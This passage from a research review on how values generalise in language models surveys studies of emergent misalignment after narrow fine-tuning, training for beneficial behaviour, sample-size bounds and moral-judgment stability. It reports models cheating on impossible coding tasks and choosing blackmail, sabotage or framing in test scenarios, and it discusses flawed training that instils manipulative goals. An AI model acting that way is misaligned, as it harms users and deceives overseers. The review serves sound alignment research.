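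Bad medical advice, by contrast, made all 12 models misaligned, and no stopping point avoided this while preserving 90 percent of what the model had learned. Some of the test questions concerned human safety, a subject close to the training, so part of the effect may not be a spread to new areas. Even so, the success of early stopping with code doesn't contradict Soligo and colleagues, who worked with medical advice. Betley and colleagues were already sceptical of early stopping, because one model they tested, with 32 billion weights, kept getting better at insecure code after its misalignment had begun to grow.

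Researchers disagree about how model size influences the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein found stronger effects in larger models, while *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in models with only half a billion weights, trained on datasets designed to produce it more reliably. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size among eight open models.

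Domingues and colleagues also tested whether "misaligned" describes one kind of change. They fine-tuned the eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, flattery and dangerous advice, leaving out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is how often the original model shows the behaviour and r′ is how often the fine-tuned model does. If a rate rises from 50 to 75 percent, Δ is 0.5, because the behaviour has increased by half of the amount possible.

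The average Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Both extremes may be misleading, because Ministral also lost some general ability, which can make answers look worse, and the fine-tuning method was applied to only part of Qwen's unusual architecture.

Betley's eight questions gave a fairly good estimate of how much a model had changed overall, but a poor one of which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. For instance, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions in this study, yet it increased discrimination by 0.18. The models' bad conduct spreads well beyond the training topic, but not equally to everything people would call bad.

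### Does good conduct spread too?

If training on one kind of bad act makes a model worse in general, training on one kind of good act might make it better. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5 percent of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations about health and rewarded beneficial behaviour in them. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, this one did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and 14 of the improvements were statistically significant. On a test of whether models cheat at impossible programming tasks, its score rose from 0.14 to 0.40, where higher is better. One test showed a significant decline.

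In a related experiment with conversations from many fields, rewarding beneficial behaviour significantly improved seven of ten test scores, but rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations improved none. The improvement therefore came from the behaviour the researchers rewarded, not from exposure to the topics. The model trained on many fields also refused more requests, but it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases that neither model refused.

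This kind of training may also limit later damage. Jagadeesh and colleagues took the model trained on many fields and fine-tuned it on bad medical advice. Its health scores fell nearly as much as those of a comparison model, but its score on a general misalignment test fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the comparison model. The comparison model had not been through this stage of reinforcement learning, so the protection might come from reinforcement learning in general.

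The health training covered one topic but encouraged a broad range of "beneficial" traits, including honesty, fairness and caution. A model that learns to be honest about medicine and is then honest about programming has applied the same trait to a new topic, which is a smaller jump than going from writing flawed code to recommending murder.

In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) used narrower examples. They started with a small model that answered more than 90 percent of harmful requests unsafely, and fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe responses to one kind of request, for help with either harassment or illegal acts. The rate of harmful answers across a wide range of requests fell by at least 56 percentage points, and the models also improved on a type of request that the researchers had filtered out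 of the training data.

Safe responses often decline the request, so the model might have learned only to refuse. To check for something more specific, Del Pinal and colleagues wrote four versions of the safe responses, based on the consequences of acts, moral duties, virtues, and the principle that AI should serve human ends. They then asked the trained models to say whether they endorsed various ethical statements. Even after narrow training, models trained on the consequentialist responses favoured utilitarian statements, while those trained on the duty-based responses favoured statements about moral rules. The pattern was weaker for the principle of serving humans. The models had learned more than a general tendency to be good, although some of the agreement may come from wording that the responses and the statements shared.

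Evans also expects good conduct to spread, but thinks this will help developers less than the spread of bad conduct hurts them. There are many ways to be bad, and almost any of them is a problem. Developers want a specific, detailed kind of good behaviour, and they need it to be extremely reliable. With a billion monthly users, a failure in one case out of a thousand would affect many people. A general push towards goodness can improve a model's behaviour without teaching it exactly where the boundaries lie.

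### Human morality or a stereotype of villainy?

Wang and colleagues describe the replies of misaligned models as "stereotypically malicious", and many of them read like caricature. Evans mentions a model that added Hitler's cabinet to the guest list for a historical dinner party and another that wrote about travelling back in time to kill Einstein in his crib. People who write careless code or give poor medical advice rarely want to do such things. All these acts are wrong by human moral standards, but it doesn't follow that someone who commits one is likely to commit the rest. A model could classify the acts correctly and still have a stereotyped idea of the people who commit them.

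Training on odd tastes can also cause misalignment, which is another reason to suspect a stereotype. Li and colleagues studied models trained to express unpopular preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The resulting misalignment direction had a cosine similarity of 0.80 to the one for bad medical advice. Liking bad recorder music isn't immoral, so the direction may represent something closer to "a person whom others dislike". However, both datasets consisted of ordinary questions and answers. When the researchers rewrote the tastes as code, the similarity fell to −0.12, so the shared format probably explains much of the original similarity.

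The experiment with requested insecure code is evidence for a more moral concept, because people also judge a security flaw differently when a teacher has asked for it than when a programmer hides it from a customer. Domingues and colleagues found differences between datasets, which is evidence against a single stock villain, though a model could have learned several.

Researchers generated much of the harmful training data by telling language models to misbehave. For the medical examples, they asked GPT-4o for plausible but subtly wrong advice. The fine-tuned model may partly be inferring that instruction, which is short and describes a malicious author. Betley and colleagues note that mistaken answers written by people also caused broad misalignment in earlier work, but that misalignment was strongly associated with incoherent replies. A clearer test would use well-meant acts that cause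 serious harm, because a model that had learned only what malicious people are like could recognise a poisoner but overlook a kind doctor whose treatment does more damage than the disease.

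## How few examples are enough to teach a value?

A few hundred or a few thousand fine-tuning examples can make a model behave better or worse overall. Teaching it one particular value, including which cases the value covers, is harder. The number of examples needed depends largely on how many possible rules the learner has to choose among.

### A bound from counting rules

Suppose a learner always picks a rule that it can state in K bits and that fits all its training examples. Learning theorists have a standard bound on the number of examples m that such a learner needs:

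m ≥ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here ε is the share of new cases on which the rule may be wrong, and δ is the acceptable risk of learning a rule that is worse than that. The natural logarithm, ln, converts bits into the units used in the proof. *CSE 522*, a set of lecture notes (Karlin, 2017), gives the proof in a few lines. A bad rule, one that is wrong on at least a share ε of cases, fits a random example with probability at most 1 − ε. It fits m of them with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are 2ᴷ rules of K bits, so the probability that any bad one fits all the examples is at most 2ᴷe^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ gives the bound.

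With ε and δ both at 0.05, the learner has a 95 percent chance of finding a rule that is right at least 95 percent of the time if it has this many examples:

| What the learner has to find | K | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| A long rule | 1,000 bits | About 13,900 |
| A short rule | 50 bits | About 750 |
| One of roughly 1,000 ready-made concepts | 10 bits | About 200 |

K is the length of the rule in the learner's own vocabulary (its conditional description length), so pretraining can move a value from the top of this table to the bottom. If a model already has a usable concept of harm, the examples only need to distinguish it from the alternatives. High reliability still takes many examples. A learner choosing among 1,000 concepts would need about 9,900 examples to limit errors to one in 1,000 cases instead of one in 20.

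These numbers are sufficient but not always necessary. *Sharpening Occam's Razor* shows that the bound is within a constant factor of the true minimum for classes of rules flexible enough to label a large set of cases in every possible way. A thousand ready-made concepts may be much less flexible, in which case fewer examples could be enough.

The guarantee covers only new cases from the same source as the training cases. If considerate replies are always polite in that source, "approve polite answers" fits every example, and the guarantee also applies to that rule, because it will rarely be wrong on new replies from that source. The bound also assumes that the learner chooses among short rules and that one of them fits. A model whose 1,000 concepts include politeness but not consideration can't learn consideration from 200 examples by choosing among those concepts.

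A teacher who chooses the examples can teach a concept with far fewer than one who draws them at random. Ten yes-or-no questions can identify one concept among 1,024 if each question rules out half of the remaining concepts and every answer is correct. For values, the useful questions are those to which the candidate rules give different answers, such as whether a rude but considerate reply is acceptable. *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) reports that language models don't naturally ask such questions. It adds a procedure that picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty most. With this procedure, the model found suitable products in a simplified online shop after fewer questions.

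### Learning from similar cases

A child who gets into trouble for stealing sweets doesn't usually need a separate lesson about stealing toys. A learner can generalise in this way from few examples if it treats acts as similar when people do. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride or taking a break from remote work to stretch.

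A simple learning program was given a fixed table of how similar each action was to every other. One version of the table came from people's ratings and 20 others from language models. The program learned only how good the actions were. At each step it chose one of ten randomly offered actions and received a score close to that action's average human rating on a scale of 0 to 100. It had 1,000 steps to learn about 25 of the actions, then 1,000 more in which it chose among the other 25 without learning further.

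Their theory predicts scores for new actions with the formula

ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

In this formula, y contains the scores of the known actions. K, previously a number of bits, is now a table of the similarities among the known actions, and K* contains their similarities to new ones. Suppose two known actions have scores of −40 and −20, where 0 is neutral, and their similarity to each other is 0.5. If each has a similarity of 0.6 to a new action, the formula predicts a score of −24 for it. A learner that puts those two similarities at 0.2 predicts only −8, so it would be far less wary of the new action. That is a shift of 16 points. Misjudging the similarity between the two known actions by the same 0.4 would shift the prediction by about 5 points if the estimate were too high, or 9 if it were too low.

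Wynn and colleagues conclude that a learner's predictions get worse as its similarities depart from the teacher's, and that errors in K* matter more than errors in K. But they measure error against the predictions of a learner with the teacher's similarities, not against the teacher's actual verdicts. Their theory therefore assumes that the teacher's similarities are a good guide to the value.

In more than 2,300 simulated runs, they built the similarity table from invented moral scores and then scrambled some of it. The closer the table was to the original, the fewer steps the program needed to learn (correlations of −0.61 to −0.74, depending on the type of program) and the fewer immoral choices it made (−0.70 to −0.80). With a badly scrambled table, the program did worse than one that ignored similarity.

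The table gives correlations across the language models between how human-like a model's similarities were and how well the program did using them. With human ratings, the relation was weaker during learning and stronger on new actions. A "bad choice" is an action that people rated below 50.

| Value to be learned | Average score while learning | Bad choices while learning | Average score on new actions | Bad choices on new actions |
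|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

More human-like similarities helped with new actions for all four of the other values: compassion, loyalty, social status and popularity. Difficulty was the only exception among the ten, and Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because people differ too much in what they find difficult.

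For morality, integrity, compassion and loyalty, programs whose measures of similarity were more human-like made slightly more bad choices while learning. Wynn and colleagues explain that these were mostly actions rated just under 50, and that the same programs chose far fewer of the worst actions. A safety test that only counts bad choices would miss this difference in severity.

They also tried a table that treated actions as similar if their descriptions had similar lengths. After learning about morality from only 25 actions, the program made about 18 bad choices in 1,000 on new actions with the human table, and about 438 with the length table. So 25 examples can teach a program a lot if it has the right similarities. However, it had 1,000 steps to try them, an average of 40 per action.

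### Do similarity ratings already contain the verdict?

The people who rated similarity very likely took morality into account, even though the question they answered didn't mention it. The descriptions came from the justice section of the ETHICS dataset, and refusing to pay a taxi driver resembles stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper mainly because both cheat somebody out of money.

Wynn and colleagues say that human-like similarities help even when they don't directly correlate with the value to be learned, but their results for different values leave room for doubt. The benefit on new actions was large for morality and integrity, smaller for enjoyability and absent for difficulty, as we would expect if the similarity ratings reflected a general sense of good and bad. A stricter test would remove from the similarity ratings whatever the moral ratings can predict, then measure how much of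 the benefit remains.

If the similarities do contain moral information, the program needed few verdicts only because the similarities had already given it much of the answer. Collecting them took 28,000 comparisons, 140 from each of 200 people, whereas rating the morality of all 50 actions took 1,000 ratings from 20 people. The same comparisons could be used for all ten values, though, and a language model's similarities come from pretraining, so they require no new comparisons from people. But even the most human-like of these, from GPT-4, had a correlation of only 0.40 with people's.

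Chat models had little to learn from this task. Wynn and colleagues gave nine of them a prompt listing past actions and scores and asked them to choose the next action. Most averaged less than one immoral choice per run, presumably because developers had already trained them extensively on human preferences.

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested in larger models whether internal similarity between two values predicts how far teaching one also teaches the other. The researchers trained four base models on one value at a time, using either 4,000 pairs of answers or 5,000 generated prompts with suitable answers, and measured the effect on 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted how far training on one affected the other, with a correlation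 of 0.05. Similarity between the model's activations when it applied the two values predicted this much better, at 0.45 out of a best possible score of about 0.89. A developer who uses the names of values to predict which ones a dataset will teach is therefore likely to be wrong.

### Giving a network a human prior

Engineers can also give a network suitable biases on purpose. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024) starts from a Bayesian model of how people learn simple categories. The model's prior gives each possible rule a probability before any examples arrive, with higher probabilities for shorter rules. A typical rule is "feature 3 is present and feature 2 is absent".

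Marinescu and colleagues drew 10,000 rules from this prior and produced up to 20 labelled examples of each, with some labels deliberately wrong. They then used meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it learns the next one quickly. The method looks for starting weights θ that minimise

Σ L_test(θ − α∇L_train(θ))

The expression in brackets is the network's weights after one short step of training on examples of a single rule, where α is the step size. L_test is the network's error on test objects for that rule, and the sum runs over all the rules. The method therefore favors starting weights that are easy to improve over weights that already give the right answers.

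In a classic experiment, learners see nine of 16 objects with labels and then classify all 16. The prepared network's answers in this experiment accounted for 95 percent of the variation in people's answers. An ordinary network with the same design accounted for none of it, because it gave every object the same probability of 0.52. Its training had evidently been too short for it to learn anything, so the comparison shows how much faster the prepared network learned but doesn't show what an ordinary one could learn with more training.

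The prepared network did worse when the correct rule was rare under the prior, such as "features 3 and 4 are both present or both absent", which takes a long formula to state. For that rule, the network accounted for 56 percent of the variation in people's answers, compared with 95 percent for the Bayesian model it had learned from. This is a concern for teaching values because a moral rule with several exceptions would also be long and rare.

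The larger obstacle is that somebody has to write down the prior. A few lines of grammar can generate every logical rule about four features, but nobody has a grammar for the things people care about. Researchers have made more progress on the narrower problem of working out what one user wants. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), a Bayesian teacher chooses informative questions and updates its beliefs after each answer. Language models then learn to imitate the teacher from a few thousand artificial conversations, which record its beliefs as well as its actions. The hidden facts in these conversations don't overlap with those in the test.

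Including the beliefs may be important. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) points out that different beliefs can lead to the same choice. A model trained to copy a Bayesian teacher's choices may therefore match them without keeping track of what the user probably wants.

### Teaching principles and reasons

A yes-or-no verdict contains at most one bit of information, so 200 verdicts contain at most 200 bits. A sentence that explains a verdict can contain far more than one bit, and it can directly rule out a surface feature as the reason for the verdict.

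*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset of human preferences. A user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer apologises for not speaking the language and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other, which the rater preferred, is longer and asks what the two odd words mean. The rater explained in writing that the first answer seemed snarky and dismissive. Someone who saw only the preference might conclude instead that the rater likes detail.

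Bell and colleagues used a language model to turn many such explanations into general principles. They added principles from a survey in which people described how AI should behave, then compared the resulting list with one inferred from preferences alone. Of 51 participants, 41 personally preferred the new list. The survey probably accounts for much of this advantage, because people who preferred the new list often mentioned safety, ethics or fairness. Raters rarely mention these when comparing ordinary answers. Words related to fairness appeared in 0.7 percent of the explanations and 11.5 percent of the survey responses. Even a large set of ordinary preference data may therefore contain very few examples of a value that matters mostly in rare situations. Liu and colleagues similarly had to drop 17 of their 66 values from one kind of training because six public datasets didn't contain enough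 suitable pairs.

*Teaching Claude Why*, an Anthropic study (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), compares training a model on good behavior alone with training that also includes the reasons for it. The tests put a model in a fictional situation where it could achieve its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22 percent of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the assistant in the training data also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

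In a third dataset, the users rather than the assistant faced the dilemmas, and the assistant gave them careful advice based on Claude's constitution. Training on its 3 million tokens worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of situations like those in the tests. In a final step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the rate of bad acts was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

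These comparisons support teaching reasons, but the answers with reasons may also have been better in other ways. Claude also wrote those answers itself, so it could already explain why blackmail is wrong. The training seems to have taught the model to act on values it could already state, which should take less information than teaching those values from scratch.

Written principles don't always have this effect. Kutasov and colleagues reduced a model's rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent by training it on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. In related experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI made little difference in realistic conversations and tasks. The studies used different documents,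 models and later training, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

### What the labels convey

The bound assumes that one of the learner's rules fits every label. When people disagree, no rule can match all their verdicts, and Karlin gives a second bound for such cases:

m ≥ ln(2 · 2ᴷ/δ) / (2ε²)

With this many examples, every rule's error on the training set is probably within ε of its error on new cases. Because ε is now squared, choosing among 1,000 ready-made concepts takes about 2,100 examples instead of 200. If 30 percent of verdicts go against the majority, even the best rule will disagree with 30 percent of them.

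Some of that disagreement follows a pattern that a learner could use. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), a language model reads one person's ratings and writes a short summary of the values behind them. The summaries kept at least 70 percent of the useful information in the ratings, more than facts such as age or gender did. A learner given these summaries can attribute opposite verdicts to differences in people's values instead of having to treat them as noise.

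Labels can also be consistently wrong for the purpose, and then more examples only make the learner more certain of the wrong boundary. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes, covering office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in meals. One group of people said which features an item had, without knowing about the code. Another group read the code and said whether the item broke it. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people from each group labelled each item.

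An item breaks the code if it has any of the three features, so both methods should give the same result. But the factual labels implied more violations for all four codes. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. The gap remained when the researchers told the first group about the setting, for instance that the meals should be healthy. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer is effectively an accusation, because a false accusation can harm someone.

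As a result, networks trained on the factual labels reported too many violations. They lost as much accuracy as they would have if 20 to 40 percent of the labels had been wrong, or if 50 to 95 percent of the data had been missing. The codes were invented and the participants came from a single online platform, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere. But a developer who wants to teach a model "harmful" could easily make the same mistake by asking raters whether a reply mentions a weapon or could upset someone. Raters can answer those questions more consistently than they can judge whether the reply is harmful, but a model trained on the answers would probably flag replies that the same raters would not call harmful.

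## Do learned value boundaries hold in new kinds of case?

The guarantee about sample size doesn't apply to kinds of case that nobody thought to include in training, but a category such as "person" or "harm" has to cover those too.

### The suspended brain

A frozen brain would be a new kind of case for a system that learned "person" from living people and ordinary objects. The system might treat the brain like a rock because it is cold and silent and its cells use no energy, but destroying it would end any chance of bringing the person back.

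A simple scoring rule shows why the examples can't settle the case. Suppose the system gives everything it encounters the score

a · (alive now) + b · (could be conscious later)

where each bracket is 1 or 0, and calls anything that scores above 0.5 a person. Every living person in the examples scores a + b, and every object scores 0. Training can therefore push a + b towards 1, but it leaves the split between a and b open. The frozen brain, if revival is possible, scores b alone. A learner with a simplicity bias would tend to drop one of the two terms. It would probably keep "alive now", which is much easier to detect.

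A teacher who anticipated this could add examples that have one property but not the other, but there will be other cases that the teacher doesn't foresee. Stuart Armstrong's *Value generalisation theory of change* (2026) lists several, including hive minds, human-like minds designed to have inhuman preferences, and imperfect computer copies of a person. A brain is almost certainly chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow, so no copy will behave exactly like the original. Somebody has to make a value judgement about which differences matter. Most people would accept a copy that chose a different breakfast but reject one that became psychotic.

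Language models have an advantage here because people have written about frozen brains for decades. A model trained on those arguments has probably already learned something like the second term. It has less relevant training data for a kind of mind that nobody has described.

Mistakes about values are also harder to detect than mistakes about facts. If the system predicts that the brain can't be revived, reviving it would prove the system wrong. If the system decides that the brain isn't a person and throws it away, nothing that happens to the brain afterwards contradicts that decision. Armstrong argues that unlimited observation and computing power could in principle extend empirical knowledge to new situations, but that extending values involves moral choices that observation doesn't settle.

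But people's verdicts are also facts, so a system can test its predictions of them by asking people. This works only if the system asks before it acts and people have a verdict. The disagreement about frozen brains is also partly factual, since people disagree about whether revival will ever be possible.

### Do values or capabilities generalise further?

In 2022 Soares argued that an AI's capabilities, such as prediction and planning, would generalise further than its alignment. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so a learner can reach them from many starting points. The learner's goals are a "free parameter", with no equally strong pressure towards the ones its developers wanted. Soares expected a "sharp left turn", in which a system becomes highly capable far outside its training environment but no longer behaves as well as it learned to there.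 Like Yudkowsky, Soares cited evolution and contraception as a precedent.

Soares said in advance that good answers to moral dilemmas would be little evidence against this view, since the view is about what a far more capable system would pursue. His position is consistent, but it makes the view hard to test on present systems. Soares acknowledged that sceptics might stay sceptical until it was too late.

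Others have since argued that values generalise further than capabilities, partly because pretraining text contains so much writing about values. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) goes further, arguing that people can now convey to a computer both what their words mean and what they actually prefer.

These optimists also point to reward models, which developers often make by adding a small network, sometimes a single layer, to a language model. This takes much less work than training the language model did. If such a small addition can judge answers, judging must be fairly easy for a system that already has the language model's representations. This supports the idea that a value-laden rule can be short in the right vocabulary. But this evidence covers only ordinary answers, and even there reward models have learned to favour length and a confident tone.

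They also compare judging an outcome to checking a proof, which is generally easier than finding one. The comparison works when the standard is already fixed, as the rules of logic are for any proof, however strange. But in the case of the frozen brain, the standard itself is in question.

The optimists add that a cautious system can treat an outcome as bad whenever it is unsure. This would protect the frozen brain only if the system were unsure about it. A classifier that relied on warmth and movement might be confident that the brain was an object.

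The optimists' last argument is that young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are any good at getting it. They also think few human problems come from mistaking bad outcomes for good ones. But an AI system, unlike a child, has to learn what someone else wants. People have also made terrible mistakes about who counts as a person, as slaveholders did.

### When the training signal has flaws

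The newer argument for Soares's side starts from the fact that training never rewards exactly what developers intend, because raters have blind spots and programs have bugs. General competence helps a learner do well despite these flaws, since a capable system can learn to cope with a bug or even exploit it. A model accidentally trained on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records would be worse at recalling the weather but would still learn a great deal. Good values don't help in the same way. If raters prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, a model that values sincerity will score lower than one that aims to please.

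According to this argument, a simplicity bias favours competence more than it favours human values, because the simplest rule that fits the training signal also fits its flaws. We can check when that is true using the two-part code from the experiments on surface features. Suppose one label in a hundred is wrong, always because raters approved a certain kind of flattery. A learner that ignores this pattern needs about 0.08 bits per label to record the errors. If describing the flattery takes 500 bits, ignoring it gives a shorter total code for 1,000 labels, where the errors take only 81 bits. Beyond about 6,200 labels, the total code is shorter if the rule includes the raters' mistake.

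So the simplicity bias protects the intended rule only up to a certain amount of data. Random errors would not overcome this bias, since no short rule predicts them. The calculation describes an ideal learner, and real training may settle on a feature the model already has. Developers can also remove flaws they discover. Still, the calculation supports the pessimists on one point, that more data of the same kind can make a learned value worse.

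The pessimists also argue that a model will tend to correct errors in its capabilities, but not necessarily errors in its values. If a model has wrongly learned that calculations with logarithms usually give answers starting with the digit 2, it will get inconsistent results when it designs a bridge, which gives it a reason to look for the error. But if flawed training has taught a model both to be nice and to make people depend on it, and it notices the second desire, it will judge that desire by its current values, which include the desire itself. It might reject the desire, or it might keep it and give up being nice.

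The pessimists accept that a model that wanted to have the values its developers intended would have a reason to correct itself, but they say developers would first have to instil that wish without similar flaws. A small flaw in the wish might be manageable, though, if the wish still led the model to ask people about doubtful cases.

A model can know what people value without caring about it, so the two sides are partly answering different questions. The optimists' evidence is mostly about whether models can judge what people value, while the pessimists are mostly arguing about what a system pursues. They disagree directly about whether developers will have time to correct mistakes. In a comment on *Sharp left turn discourse*, an optimist expects capabilities to grow fairly smoothly, so that developers can learn from each generation of models and add whatever was missing from its training.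 The commenter warns that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement could undermine this argument.

### Value generalisation as a research aim

Armstrong regards value generalisation, the ability to extend values to new situations, as vital for alignment, and wants researchers to work on it directly. An AI's goals refer to features of its model of the world, such as "money", "lives" or "happiness". When the AI moves to a better model, those features may no longer exist in the same form, which Armstrong calls model splintering. The AI then has to carry its goals over to the new model. For example, a system that came to describe the world in terms of quantum fields would need a new way to apply "prevent human suffering".

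Armstrong thinks unusual cases will matter more for AI than their rarity suggests. A system that searches for the best way to achieve a goal will find the situations where its definition of the goal is easiest to satisfy, and in those situations the definition often no longer matches what people meant. A rule that is right in 99.9 percent of ordinary situations could therefore be wrong in most of the situations the system chooses to bring about.

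Supporters of this research distinguish three ways of extending a category. In naive generalisation, the system applies what it has learned without detecting that the situation has changed, like an image classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them. In guided generalisation, people watch the system and keep correcting it. In explicit generalisation, the system detects that a case doesn't fit, identifies the relevant concepts, and weighs them. Supporters think language models are already good at weighing concepts but poor at choosing the relevant ones.

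Their example comes from an old story in which Plato defined a human being as a featherless biped and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. A user told Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, about a scientist who had defined humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. In the user's story, a listener then grabbed "one of his fellows" by the neck and argued that this small, pale and rather stupid individual wasn't a real human. Claude answered that the individual was human, and mentioned Diogenes and his chicken without considering that the individual might be a chicken.

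This is weak evidence of a general defect. "Fellows" normally means people, as the user conceded, and many human readers would make the same mistake. "Chicken" is also a natural category, so the error had nothing to do with values. But the example does illustrate that a language model is limited to the features the writer chose to describe, while someone at the scene would see the feathers on the floor.

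It is less clear whether this skill needs its own research programme. Critics ask how anyone could verify that a system extends values well, since the cases that matter most have no agreed answers. Supporters hope to build a theory of generalisation precise enough to test, but admit that the same methods would probably also make AI systems more capable. *Broadening the training set for alignment* suggests a more conventional approach: training models on more kinds of decision in more contexts, which could include whether to evade human control and what to do with great power. It warns that such training could backfire if it amounted to lying to a system intelligent enough to notice.

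### The same dilemma in different words

If a description determines the verdict, retelling the same events differently should sometimes change the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* with 2,939 personal dilemmas from an online forum. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided whether the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was at fault. Another model rewrote each dilemma in 11 ways while keeping the conflict the same. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them preserved the conflict.

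The table shows the share of verdicts that changed. The last three rows come from a smaller test in which the researchers kept 100 dilemmas unchanged and varied how they asked for the verdict.

| What changed | Different verdict |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three runs did not all agree) | 8.3% |
| A minor detail, such as the weather | 7.5% |
| An added remark, such as "others agree with me" | 10.8% |
| The narration, retold in a neutral first or third person | 24.3% |
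| The order, with the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| The place of the instructions in the prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions at all, only the dilemma | 55.0% |

Changing minor details altered verdicts no more than chance variation between runs did, but retelling the story altered many more. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute this to narrative perspective. Much of the effect must have another source, such as the loss of the forum's style and vocabulary, because the posts were already in the first person and rewriting them in a neutral first person still changed 21.3 percent of verdicts. Rewriting them in the third person changed 27.3 percent.

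The 55 percent figure is also uncertain, because without instructions the models gave free-form advice that another model had to translate into a verdict. When two people translated a sample of the answers, they agreed only 66 percent of the time. But they agreed 89 percent of the time on whether an answer blamed the narrator, and the share of answers that put the fault on the narrator alone fell from 38 to 9 percent without instructions. A user who simply describes a quarrel is much less likely to be told that it was their own fault than a benchmark would suggest.

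The unstable verdicts were mostly in unclear cases. Rewriting the dilemma changed a model's verdict 8.9 percent of the time when it had blamed the other person, compared with 54 percent when it had blamed no one. In one dilemma, a man questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one, but when the man added "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three blamed him.

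The experiment shows that a verdict from one prompt is a poor measure of where a model draws its boundary in unclear cases. We can't conclude from it that models are less steady than people, because nobody asked people to judge the rewritten dilemmas.

Newer models look steadier in a small test. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) collected yes-or-no verdicts on 100 scenarios from five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ten of the scenarios came in two wordings, and every model gave the same verdict for both wordings in at least nine of the ten pairs. This test is easier than the one with forum dilemmas because it has two possible verdicts instead of five, and less precise because it has only ten pairs.

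All five models agreed on 79 scenarios. Madur describes agreement on the other 21 as near chance, but that is largely because those scenarios were selected for disagreement. The reported averages imply that four of the five models still gave the same verdict in about 15 of the 21. Letting the models reason first changed between 1 and 9 percent of verdicts, depending on the model. There were no human verdicts for comparison.

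A stable boundary can still be in the wrong place. A system that always called the frozen brain an object would pass any test that only reworded the question, even if that answer were wrong. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) therefore tests consistency and validity separately. It checks consistency by reversing the order of the options. To check validity, it tests whether the model sides too readily with the person telling the story and whether it finds the right moral in a rewritten classic fable.

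### New meanings in familiar words

A stricter test changes the meaning of a case but keeps most of its words. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 descriptions of actions from earlier research and changed a few words in each, sometimes only one letter. 374 people in the United States and four models rated the actions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

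| Action | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon in order to win | −2.51 | −3.80 |
| Running on the course in a marathon in order to win | 1.22 | −3.90 |

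Every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original descriptions, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the altered ones. People's average ratings changed by 2.20 points between the two versions, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.25 for Centaur, a model fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. Near-perfect agreement with people on familiar cases was thus very little help in predicting how these models would handle unfamiliar ones.

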